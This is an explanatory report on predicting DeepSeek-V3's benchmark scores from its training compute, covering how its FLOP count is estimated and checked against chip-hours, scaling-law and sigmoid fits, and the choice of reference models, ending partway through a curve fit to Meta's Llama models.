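# Predicting DeepSeek-V3's benchmark scores from its training compute, in retrospect

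## DeepSeek-V3 and the idea of predicting scores from compute

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 26 December 2024, with the model files free to download. On many standard tests it scored about as well as Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in a family Meta had released five months earlier, and on some it scored higher. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, roughly a twelfth of the 3.8 × 10^25 used for the Llama model. On MMLU-Pro, a wide-ranging exam for language models, DeepSeek-V3 scored 75.9% and Llama 3.1 405B scored 73.3%.

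Commentators noticed the mismatch immediately. On the day of release, the programmer Simon Willison noted that Meta had used 11 times as many GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). He also quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that this level of capability was "supposed to require clusters of closer to 16K GPUs". *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, called the model "extremely good on a per-FLOP comparison to peer models".

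Karpathy's "supposed to" implies at least a rough rule for predicting capability from compute. A retrospective prediction makes that rule explicit by fitting a curve to the compute and scores of models that were public before DeepSeek-V3. Comparing the curve's value at 3.3 × 10^24 operations with DeepSeek-V3's actual score gives an estimate of how wrong a careful outsider who knew only the compute would have been.

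Some people may know a model's training compute without being able to test the model. A company may learn how much compute a rival has used long before it can try the rival's model. A government office may have a declared figure but no access to the model, and some AI rules already sort models by training compute. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, name economists and governments among those who want forecasts of model capabilities, for regulation, taxation and safety. The declared figure is a decent substitute for testing if compute determines a model's scores to within a few points, but a poor one if a model can reach scores that people expected to require ten times the compute.

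At least one person tried a forecast around the time of release. A comment in *artemium's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, worked out DeepSeek-V3's compute from its chip-hours and concluded that the model should be smarter than Llama 3 70B, "if done well", but that matching Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be "shocking". This forecast wasn't based on compute alone, because the commenter also gave DeepSeek credit for an efficient design. The comment also distinguished benchmark scores from the impression of being smart, which is harder to measure and which a prediction of scores doesn't cover.

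### What goes into a training run

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which average about four characters each in English. During pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model, has it predict each next token, and adjusts the parameters to make the correct token a little more probable. This produces a base model, which can continue text well but is bad at following instructions. In post-training, the developer turns the base model into a chat model by training it further on example answers and on people's preferences between answers, and often works on particular skills such as coding. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the Llama family, describes both stages.

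A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in the final training run. As a rule of thumb, it is about 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

That rule assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token, which is true of dense models such as Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of its network consists of parallel sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

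Suppose one layer of such a model has eight experts with 10 million parameters each, plus 10 million parameters that all tokens share. A token arrives, say "enzyme", in the form of a list of numbers. A small component called the router computes a score for each expert from that list, and experts 3 and 7 score highest. The layer runs those two, skips the other six, and adds the two outputs together, weighted by their scores. The next token might go to experts 1 and 3. (Nobody assigns subjects to experts; the router's preferences come out of training like everything else.)

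Ignoring the router, this layer has 90 million total parameters, of which 30 million are active on any one token. The total determines how much memory the layer takes up, while the active count determines how much arithmetic it needs. That is about 180 million FLOP per training token, compared with 540 million for a dense layer of the same stored size.

DeepSeek (2024) reported in its release announcement that DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion (about 5.5%) are active for any given token, and that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, only slightly more. Nearly all of the twelvefold difference in compute comes from Llama having 11 times as many active parameters, although DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters in total.

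### From compute to loss

The idea that compute predicts anything about a language model rests mainly on research about loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token coming next, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 25% gives 1.39. Developers average this loss over a large body of text.

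Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls along a remarkably smooth curve as compute grows. With a well-chosen model size and plenty of data,

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C the training compute and C₀ a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. On the same slope, a model with a twelfth of another's compute should have a loss about 13% higher. The gains are small, but they kept coming over many orders of magnitude.

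Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, split compute into its two ingredients. They trained over 400 models and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is a floor: text is partly unpredictable, and no model gets below that. The other two terms are the penalties for having too small a model and too little data.

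Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, they would make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the earlier advice to extrapolation from the early part of training runs. It also stresses that the later work's rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, is only a way to get the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Many developers deliberately use far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run.

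To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model from their laboratory. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. On the exam MMLU, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. A forecaster who knew only the compute would have had to predict the same score for both. This 7.6-point gap, between two models from one laboratory with much the same architecture and data, appeared nearly three years before DeepSeek-V3.

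Losses from different companies aren't comparable, because they depend on the test text and on how each company splits text into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues warn that for this reason their constants have no fundamental meaning. So although loss is predictable enough to be the natural choice for DeepSeek-V3 as well, this report predicts scores on benchmarks that DeepSeek-V3 and its rivals have in common.

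### From compute to a benchmark score

Five benchmarks matter most here.

- MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, has four-option questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.
- MMLU-Pro, by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, is a harder successor with 12,032 questions in 14 fields, most of them with ten options.
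- GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry which, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains, two experts answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong.
- MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, and the final answer must match exactly.
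- HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks in Python, and a solution counts if it passes a set of tests.

A compute-to-benchmark fit is a curve that gives the expected benchmark score for a given amount of training compute. It can't be a power law like the one for loss, because scores have a minimum and a maximum. On a four-option test, a model that knows nothing gets about 25%, and the maximum is 100%, or a bit less if the answer key contains mistakes.

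Both flat stretches appear in the history of MMLU. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 on it, the versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, so a fivefold increase in size made almost no difference. The version with 175 billion scored 43.9%. By 2024, scores had levelled off near the top of the scale. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% in March 2023, and Wang and colleagues found that most of the leading models of the following year still scored between 86% and 87%. They attributed this partly to wrong or unanswerable questions, which lower the highest score a model can achieve.

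The usual way to draw a curve with two flat ends and a steep middle is a sigmoid, or S-curve:

score = g + (u − g) / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀C − m)))

Here g is the guessing score, u the ceiling, m the position of the midpoint (as a power of ten of compute) and k the steepness. The gain from extra compute depends on the starting point on the curve. With invented values of 25% for g, 100% for u and 2 for k, a tenfold increase in compute centred on the midpoint raises the score from 45% to 80%. The same increase starting one and a half powers of ten above the midpoint raises it from 96.4% to 99.5%.

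So two models can tie on a nearly saturated benchmark despite a huge difference in compute, and the tie is weak evidence that anything unusual happened. A prediction that misses by three points on such a benchmark may also correspond to a tenfold error in compute. Harder benchmarks are more informative. Wang and colleagues found GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo one point apart on MMLU but nine points apart on the harder MMLU-Pro.

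Scores are also less regular than loss, and the flat ends are only part of the reason. Schaeffer and colleagues traced another cause using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Loss depends only on the probability that the model gives the right answer, whereas accuracy depends on whether that probability exceeds the probability of every wrong option. For example, a small model might give the right option 30% and the most likely wrong one 25%, while a larger model gives the right option 40% but a wrong one 45%. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer, but its score on the question drops from 1 to 0.

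They measured this effect on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. For about 90% of the questions, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the right answer was above 0.75. Once they compared the right answer with the other options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and scoring each answer as simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

Prediction can still work. Meta forecast the ARC Challenge score of Llama 3.1 405B before training it. Its researchers first used small models, trained with at most 10^22 FLOP, to relate compute to the log-probability of the correct answers. They then used a sigmoid to relate that log-probability to accuracy, adding the older Llama 2 models at this stage. (*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) treats this kind of approach, which goes through loss, as the traditional one.) The forecast extrapolated to 3,800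 times the compute of the largest small model, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that it was only slightly low. ARC Challenge was a relatively easy benchmark to forecast, though, because the finished chat model scored 96.9%, well into the flat part of the curve.

More recent papers disagree about how well compute predicts scores. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) skips the middle step by fitting accuracy directly to compute, and finds accuracy predictable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some tasks improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse, and that no simple family of curves fits them all. Logistic (S-shaped) curves still had an average error of only 3.56% over 66 tasks, which would be accurate enough for a question about a twelvefold difference in compute.

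But Meta was forecasting its own model, with its own data and methods. A fit for DeepSeek-V3 has to use models from several companies, which differ in many ways besides compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can shift scores substantially while pretraining compute stays the same. In the original MMLU results, UnifiedQA, a model with 11 billion parameters and extra training on question-answering data, scored 48.9%, five points above the GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Even the wording of the prompt changes scores, by 4 to 5 points on MMLU and about 2 on MMLU-Pro in the tests that Wang and colleagues ran with 24 prompt styles. Prompt wording alone could therefore explain a gap of two or three points between DeepSeek-V3 and a fitted curve.

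## How much compute DeepSeek-V3's training used

The figure of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 comes from the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

The six counts the work that one parameter causes when one token passes through the model in training. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, the parameter multiplies one incoming number and the layer adds the product to a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass then works out how to change the parameters so as to reduce the error. It needs two more multiply-and-add steps for each parameter. One finds how the error depends on the parameter itself. The other finds how the error depends on the incoming number, which the previous layer needs for its own correction. These steps take 4 FLOP, which makes 6 in all. For N parameters and D tokens, the training compute C is

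C ≈ 6ND

For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the active parameters. The research group Epoch AI gives the same rule in *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind its database of AI models.

The 37 billion active parameters are easy to check, because the model's files are public. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists the parameters layer by layer. Each of the 61 layers has 187 million parameters for attention (the step that draws in information from earlier tokens), or 11.4 billion in total. The first three layers are dense, and their other parameters add 1.2 billion. In each of the other 58 layers, a token goes through eight experts that the router picks from 256, plus one expert that every token uses. These nine experts have 44 million parameters each, which adds 23.0 billion across the 58 layers. The routers and the final output step bring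 the sum to 36.6 billion. The table that turns tokens into numbers holds another 0.9 billion, but the model only looks up entries in it and does no multiplication there.

With DeepSeek's rounded figure and its 14.8 trillion tokens,

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

### What the rule leaves out

Attention also involves arithmetic that doesn't involve the parameters. The model compares each token with the earlier tokens in the text, and the amount of arithmetic this takes grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads (parallel comparisons) in each layer and was pretrained on stretches of 4,096 tokens. If we allow for a token having on average only half the stretch before it, Epoch AI's formula for attention layers gives about 10 billion FLOP per token for the comparisons in the forward pass. The parameters take 73 billion, so the comparisons add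 about 14%.

DeepSeek also trained the model to predict the token after the next one, a technique called multi-token prediction. This needs an extra layer, which DeepSeek releases with the model as a separate module of 14 billion parameters. For any one token, the module uses only about 1.6 billion parameters, including a second use of the output step, which together add roughly 4% to the training compute.

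The last omission is recomputation. To save memory, DeepSeek discarded some intermediate results during the forward pass and calculated them again during the backward pass. This added about 3% to the chips' work, but estimates of training compute normally exclude it because repeating the calculations doesn't improve the model.

The total is about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP with attention and multi-token prediction included. The simple rule's figure of 3.3 × 10^24 is better for comparisons, because the published figure for Llama 3.1 405B also comes from that rule and leaves out attention. By that rule, Llama's training compute is about twelve times DeepSeek-V3's. Using the larger total for DeepSeek-V3 alone would lower the ratio to about ten.

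Epoch AI has published two different estimates. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, an essay prompted by doubts about DeepSeek's costs, applies the rule and gets 3 × 10^24. The group's table *Compute-intensive models*, as it stood in about March 2025, recorded 4.56 × 10^24 instead, although the notes to the entry include the lower count as well. The higher estimate starts from the chips: the declared chip-hours, times an 8-bit peak speed of 1,513 trillion operations a second, times an assumed utilization of 30%. (Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic.)

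The 30% utilization is a guess and probably too high. The essay calculates a utilization of about 23% from the operation count, against the same peak, which would lower the table's figure to 3.5 × 10^24. According to its documentation, Epoch AI also prefers counting operations to estimating from hardware when the details are available, as they are here. The two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, which is small by the database's standards. This entry is labeled "Confident", which means a 90% chance of being within a factor of three.

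### Checking the count against the chips

DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* gives the declared GPU-hours as 2.66 million for pretraining, 119,000 for training the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. Pretraining would have taken the whole cluster about 54 days.

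Multiplying the pretraining hours by a chip's peak speed gives the most arithmetic the cluster could have done. The peak depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number, because it processes shorter numbers faster. DeepSeek did most of the large multiplications in 8 bits and kept some sensitive parts in 16 or more, so no single peak is exactly right.

Accounts also differ on which version of the H800 DeepSeek used. Epoch AI's essay assumes the PCIe version, which plugs into an ordinary server slot and has an 8-bit peak of about 1,500 trillion operations a second. The Next Platform presumes the faster SXM5 version, which differs from the H100 mainly in its links and its high-precision arithmetic. Epoch AI's table also lists the SXM5, but uses the PCIe version's speed. The SXM5 peaks at 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice that in 8-bit.

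| Assumed peak speed per chip (operations a second) | Most that 2.66 million GPU-hours could do | Active count (3.3 × 10^24) as a share | Total count (6.0 × 10^25) as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 989 trillion (16-bit, SXM5) | 9.5 × 10^24 | 35% | 628% |
| 1,513 trillion (8-bit, PCIe) | 1.5 × 10^25 | 23% | 411% |
| 1,979 trillion (8-bit, SXM5) | 1.9 × 10^25 | 17% | 314% |

The active parameter count implies a plausible utilization. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical utilization for large training runs. Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15–35% for H800s in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, because the chips have less bandwidth than H100s.

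*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 hours to train. Dividing its 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute by those hours gives 1.23 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, and the same division for DeepSeek-V3's pretraining gives the same figure. DeepSeek therefore got about as much arithmetic out of each GPU-hour as Meta did, and it used fewer GPU-hours because its model took less arithmetic to train.

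That is a bit surprising, because 8-bit arithmetic should have allowed DeepSeek to go faster. Epoch AI's essay, which finds it harder to explain why the run cost so much than why it cost so little, attributes the slowness to traffic between chips. The experts sit on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to eight experts in each of 58 layers. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that makes about 10^20 bytes. If all of it went over the links between servers, at 50 gigabytes a second per chip, this step alone would take more than 11 days, and several similar steps follow it. DeepSeek reduced the problem by overlapping communication with calculation and by steering tokens towards experts on nearby chips, but evidently didn't eliminate it.

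The count based on total parameters fails the same check badly. Using all 671 billion gives

6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

which is more than six times what the chips could have done at their 16-bit peak and three times their fastest 8-bit peak. At the rate DeepSeek actually achieved, the cluster would have needed about 2.7 years. So 6.0 × 10^25 can't be the amount of arithmetic in the run. It may still work as an index of capacity, since the idle experts store things that the model has learned and can use on other tokens.

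### What the declared run leaves out

The well-known figure of $5.58 million for DeepSeek-V3 is the cost of 2.79 million GPU-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It covers only the final training run, though many readers took it for the cost of developing the model. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* reports the conclusion of Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, that the all-in cost was much higher.

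Before a final run, a developer tests ideas on smaller models, generates artificial training data, and trains some models that it never releases. DeepSeek hasn't published its spending on this work, but Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they estimate 12.3% and 22.6% over roughly the following year. If DeepSeek's share fell in that range, 2.79 million GPU-hours of final training would imply a total of roughly 12 to 29 million GPU-hours. This is only a rough guide because the shares measure spending and cover everything a company worked on in the period, including other models. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so their share of the FLOP is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

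Failed attempts at the main run seem to have added little compute. DeepSeek reported that it had no irrecoverable loss spikes and never had to return to an earlier checkpoint.

Some of the research behind DeepSeek-V3 used other groups' compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each. It estimates that FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention that other researchers published in 2022, took 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP to develop, about a five-thousandth of the compute used in DeepSeek-V3's final training run.

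DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained to work through problems at length before answering, in January 2025, a month after DeepSeek-V3. The published R1 starts from the DeepSeek-V3 base model, but DeepSeek had already used outputs from a model in the R1 series to post-train the DeepSeek-V3 chat model. This may have raised the chat model's scores in mathematics and coding. The 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training don't include the training of that R1-series model.

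Epoch AI estimates that the main reinforcement learning stage of R1's training (trial and error on problems with checkable answers) used 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest uncertainty is the number of questions in each training step, which DeepSeek didn't state for R1, and the estimate could easily be too high by a factor of two. The R1 model that helped to train DeepSeek-V3 also may not have been the published one. If training that model took about the same amount of compute, including all of it would add 19% to DeepSeek-V3's total.

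Most of these omissions matter less for comparing models than for judging costs, because the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP figure for Llama 3.1 405B also covers only a final run.

### Whether the declared figures are credible

Some people doubted the reported compute figures because DeepSeek-V3 seemed too good to have been trained with so little. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of Llama 3 70B, which used about twice the compute and scored well below DeepSeek-V3. This is a weak argument that the figures are false, because it assumes that performance depends on compute closely enough to reveal a false figure, and a retrospective prediction is supposed to test that assumption. The essay attributes the difference to better algorithms and finds no evidence of underreporting.

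Another objection is that DeepSeek has many more chips than the 2,048 it declared for the run. SemiAnalysis' chip-industry report *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that DeepSeek has access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, some 10,000 of them H800s. Even if that is right, it doesn't contradict the declaration, because DeepSeek could have used 2,048 chips for this run and the rest for the experiments that the declared figure leaves out.

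NSDPI's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), a brief from a policy institute at the University of Virginia, describes DeepSeek-V3 as running mainly on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and calls a new H800 system unconfirmed. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. DeepSeek trained the model largely in 8 bits, and the brief itself notes that 8-bit training needs newer chips than the A100. The A100's 16-bit peak is 312 trillion operations a second, so 2.66 million hours on A100s would yield at most 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the run required. If DeepSeek did use A100s, the declared hours would also have to be wrong. The brief's claim that nobody has verified the compute used across all of DeepSeek's experiments is better supported.

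No outsider has published an audit of the run. *How DeepSeek Did It* summarises a later paper that describes the same cluster of 2,048 H800s, but that paper is by Chenggang Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) comes closer to an independent check. Its general cost formulas, given DeepSeek-V3's size, predict 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, near the declared 2.8 million. This shows that the declared numbers are consistent with each other but can't confirm that they are true, since the formulas take the model's design from DeepSeek.

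Anyone can inspect DeepSeek-V3's design, so any large hidden amount of compute would have to come from extra tokens. To match Llama 3.1 405B's compute with 37 billion active parameters, DeepSeek would have needed about 171 trillion tokens, eleven times as many as Meta used. If SemiAnalysis is right, DeepSeek had enough chips for this, because 10,000 H800s could have done the work in a little over four months. Getting enough text would have been harder, because DeepSeek would have had to find far more than its competitors did or train on the same text many times, with less benefit on each pass.

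A factor of two is harder to exclude. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens in the same year, so 30 trillion would have been unusual but not absurd. Training on that many tokens would also fit within the declared GPU-hours if the GPUs ran at 35% of their faster 8-bit peak speed.

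## Choosing the reference models and fitting the curve

To predict a score from DeepSeek-V3's training compute of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a forecaster needs a curve fitted to a reference set, a group of earlier models with known compute and scores. The forecaster has to pick those models, make sure their scores are comparable, choose a formula, and test the fitted curve on models left out of the fit. Most of these choices change the predicted score by a few points, and some can change it by ten.

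### Which models and which scores

DeepSeek-V3 appeared on 26 December 2024, so the reference set can contain only models that were public before that day. Later knowledge is harder to exclude, because anyone who chooses the set now knows how DeepSeek-V3 scored and could unintentionally pick models that make the gap between predicted and actual scores look large or small. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, guarded against this by publishing their fitted formulas in May 2024 and then checking them against 20 newer models collected by September, including Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3's predecessor, DeepSeek-V2. In a retrospective test, the nearest substitute is to fit the curve to several reference sets and report all the results.

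The need for known compute rules out many candidates. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose the size or training data of their leading models, and Ruan and colleagues left the compute blank even for two open models from the French company Mistral. A reference set therefore consists mostly of open models whose developers published a token count. Outsiders can't tell whether developers that withhold these figures trained their models more efficiently, in which case the curve would be too low.

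The scores also have to come from the same stage of training. In Ruan and colleagues' data, post-training raised Llama 2 7B's MMLU score from 43.8% to 47.1% but lowered Llama 2 70B's from 69.8% to 63.5%. If we fit the simple curve described below to each pair and extend it to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the two base models give 85.7% and the two chat models 75.7%. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which was trained with that much compute, scored 79.3% according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Matching stages matters even more in mathematics. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* reports that base models come close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro but fall well short of them on hard problems from MATH.

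Differences in prompts and scoring rules cause smaller errors. Meta's own scores for the two Llama 2 base models are 45.3% and 68.9%. Ruan and colleagues took most of their scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by the company Hugging Face, which runs every model through the same software. The leaderboard's score is 1.5 points lower than Meta's for the smaller model and 0.9 points higher for the larger one, which makes the fitted curve steeper. At 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the prediction from Meta's scores is 84.0%, 1.7 points lower than the prediction from the leaderboard's scores.

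### The floor, the ceiling and the simplest curve

The S-curve introduced earlier has a floor g, a ceiling u, a steepness k and a midpoint m. Rearranging its formula turns it into a straight line:

ln((score − g) / (u − score)) = k (log₁₀C − m)

The left side compares how far a model's score is above the floor, g, with how far it is below the ceiling, u. On MMLU, g is 25%, and mistakes in the answer key keep u below 100%.

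Suppose that 6% of the questions (an invented figure) have a wrong answer marked as correct. A model that knew every true answer would be marked wrong on those questions and score 94%. Llama 3.1 405B, at 85.2%, would then be 8.8 points below the maximum score instead of 14.8, and its last few points of progress would be a larger share of the remaining gap. The steepness between Llama 3.1 70B and 405B would rise from 0.56 to 0.79 without any change in the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that high error rates limit the best achievable score on some benchmarks.

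A small reference set can't determine all four of these numbers. The simplest version sets the floor at 0 and the ceiling at 100%, which leaves two:

logit(score) = a + b log₁₀C, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Two models are enough to fix a and b, where b is the slope, the amount the logit rises when compute increases tenfold. The drawback is that this curve falls towards 0 for weak models, even though they can score 25% by guessing, and keeps rising towards 100% for strong ones. It approximates MMLU scores reasonably well between roughly 45% and 85%, but poorly outside that range.

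### Published methods and their errors

Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) is the closest published match to an outsider's task of predicting a model's scores from its compute alone. Owen pools public models from many developers and fits curves to their compute and scores. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, explain that Owen's formula uses one slope and one starting level for all developers. That makes it easy to apply to a new developer, but less accurate. Ho and colleagues summarise Owen as finding that benchmark performance is moderately predictable.

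Ruan and colleagues explain why a shared curve struggles. They collected 77 base models from 21 families, where a family is a developer's series of models such as Llama 2, and recorded each model's scores on eight benchmarks. They then looked for weighted mixtures of the eight scores that capture most of the differences between models. Three mixtures captured about 97% of the variation, and the first, a measure of general ability, captured nearly 80% alone. Within a family, this general measure rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute:

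ability ≈ θ log C + ν

But θ and ν differ from family to family, so the same compute buys different amounts of ability from different developers.

To test their method, they fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the results of the other 30. On tasks such as unscrambling words and arithmetic, predictions from the ability mixtures were much more accurate than predictions from compute. Predictions from compute were reasonably accurate on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, perhaps because averaging over many tasks removes noise. But they failed on that benchmark for Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained largely on synthetic text. The ability mixtures require the new model's scores on other benchmarks, so someone who knows only DeepSeek-V3's compute can't use them.

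Maia Polo and colleagues ask for less. Their method, Sloth, assumes that a few hidden skills determine the scores on all benchmarks, and that each skill depends on the number of parameters s and the number of training tokens t:

skill = α + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ (log s)(log t)

The β values are the same for every family and only α, the family's efficiency, varies, so one tested model is enough to estimate α and predict the family's larger models. The authors used 30 families and 12 benchmarks, hid all but the smallest model in each test family, and predicted the rest. For larger models such as Llama 3 70B, the average error was about 3.5 points. For DeepSeek-V3, this would mean starting from an earlier DeepSeek model, which adds information about DeepSeek's efficiency that a forecast from compute alone leaves out.

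Ho and colleagues put models and benchmarks on one scale, using

score = σ(a (c − d))

where σ is the S-curve from 0 to 1, c is the model's capability, d the benchmark's difficulty and a its steepness. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, keeping only models with scores on more than three. In a tenfold cross-validation, which repeatedly hides a tenth of the scores and predicts them from the rest, the mean squared error was 0.0098, or a typical miss of about 10 points. So even a forecaster who knows how a model did on other benchmarks can easily be 10 points out on the next one.

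The same method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI now computes from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI also publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an index value into an expected score. The index doesn't use compute as an input, so predicting a score from compute takes two steps: estimating capability from compute, then converting capability to a score. Each step adds error.

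*Prescriptive Scaling*, a 2026 successor to these methods, estimates the best score achievable with a given amount of compute, instead of the average one. For each benchmark, it fits a sigmoid meant to lie above 98% of post-trained models. At 10^24 FLOP, this boundary is at 56.3% on MMLU-Pro. The researchers fitted the boundary to models from one period (the first ran up to June 2024) and checked it on models from the next few months. On MMLU-Pro and three other benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard MATH problems, new models exceeded the boundary more often.

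That sounds more accurate than it is, because the two percentage points refer to the share of models below the boundary. A boundary 20 points too high would also pass, since at most 100% of models can lie below it, though the paper has a second measure that penalises such a boundary. Averaged over six benchmarks, the sigmoid missed the intended share by 2.2 percentage points, and a flat line that ignored compute missed it by 3.6.

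Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, are more pessimistic about predicting downstream scores. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) where scores improved smoothly as the models' loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. The results also depended on the set-up. MMLU scores rose as loss fell in both of the studies they compared, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise were very different.

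This is weaker evidence against a fit for DeepSeek-V3 than the 39% might seem to imply. Lourie and colleagues looked for a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and they class sudden S-shaped improvement as irregular, though that is the shape a sigmoid fit assumes. Many of their tasks are also narrow, while MMLU averages over 57 subjects. MMLU can be quite predictable when the models are well controlled. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* reports errors below 2 points on MMLU and an average error of 4 points across all its tasks.

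Their warning about set-ups is harder to dismiss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss corresponds closely to capability, even across architectures, as long as the pretraining data are the same. Companies train on different data, so a reference set that mixes companies does not meet the condition under which prediction works best.

### Two curves from Meta's models

Reference sets from a single developer avoid some of that trouble. Meta published the size, token count and base MMLU score of each model in the table below, and we can calculate compute using the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The last column gives the scores listed by Ruan and colleagues. For the 8B and 70B models in the newer generation, the scores are for Llama 3, which Meta released three months before Llama 3.1 in the same sizes and with about the same amount of data.

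| Base model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter | MMLU, Meta | MMLU, Ruan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10^22 | 286 | 45.3% | 43.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 29 | 68.9% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1,875 | 66.7% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 214 | 79.3% | 79.2% |
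| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 39 | 85.2% | – |

The Llama 2 curve takes one subtraction. The logits of Meta's two scores are −0.189 and 0.795, and the larger model used exactly ten times the compute, so the slope is 0.984:

logit(score) = 0.795 + 0.984 (log₁₀C − 23.924)

where 23.924 is the logarithm of 8.4 × 10^23.

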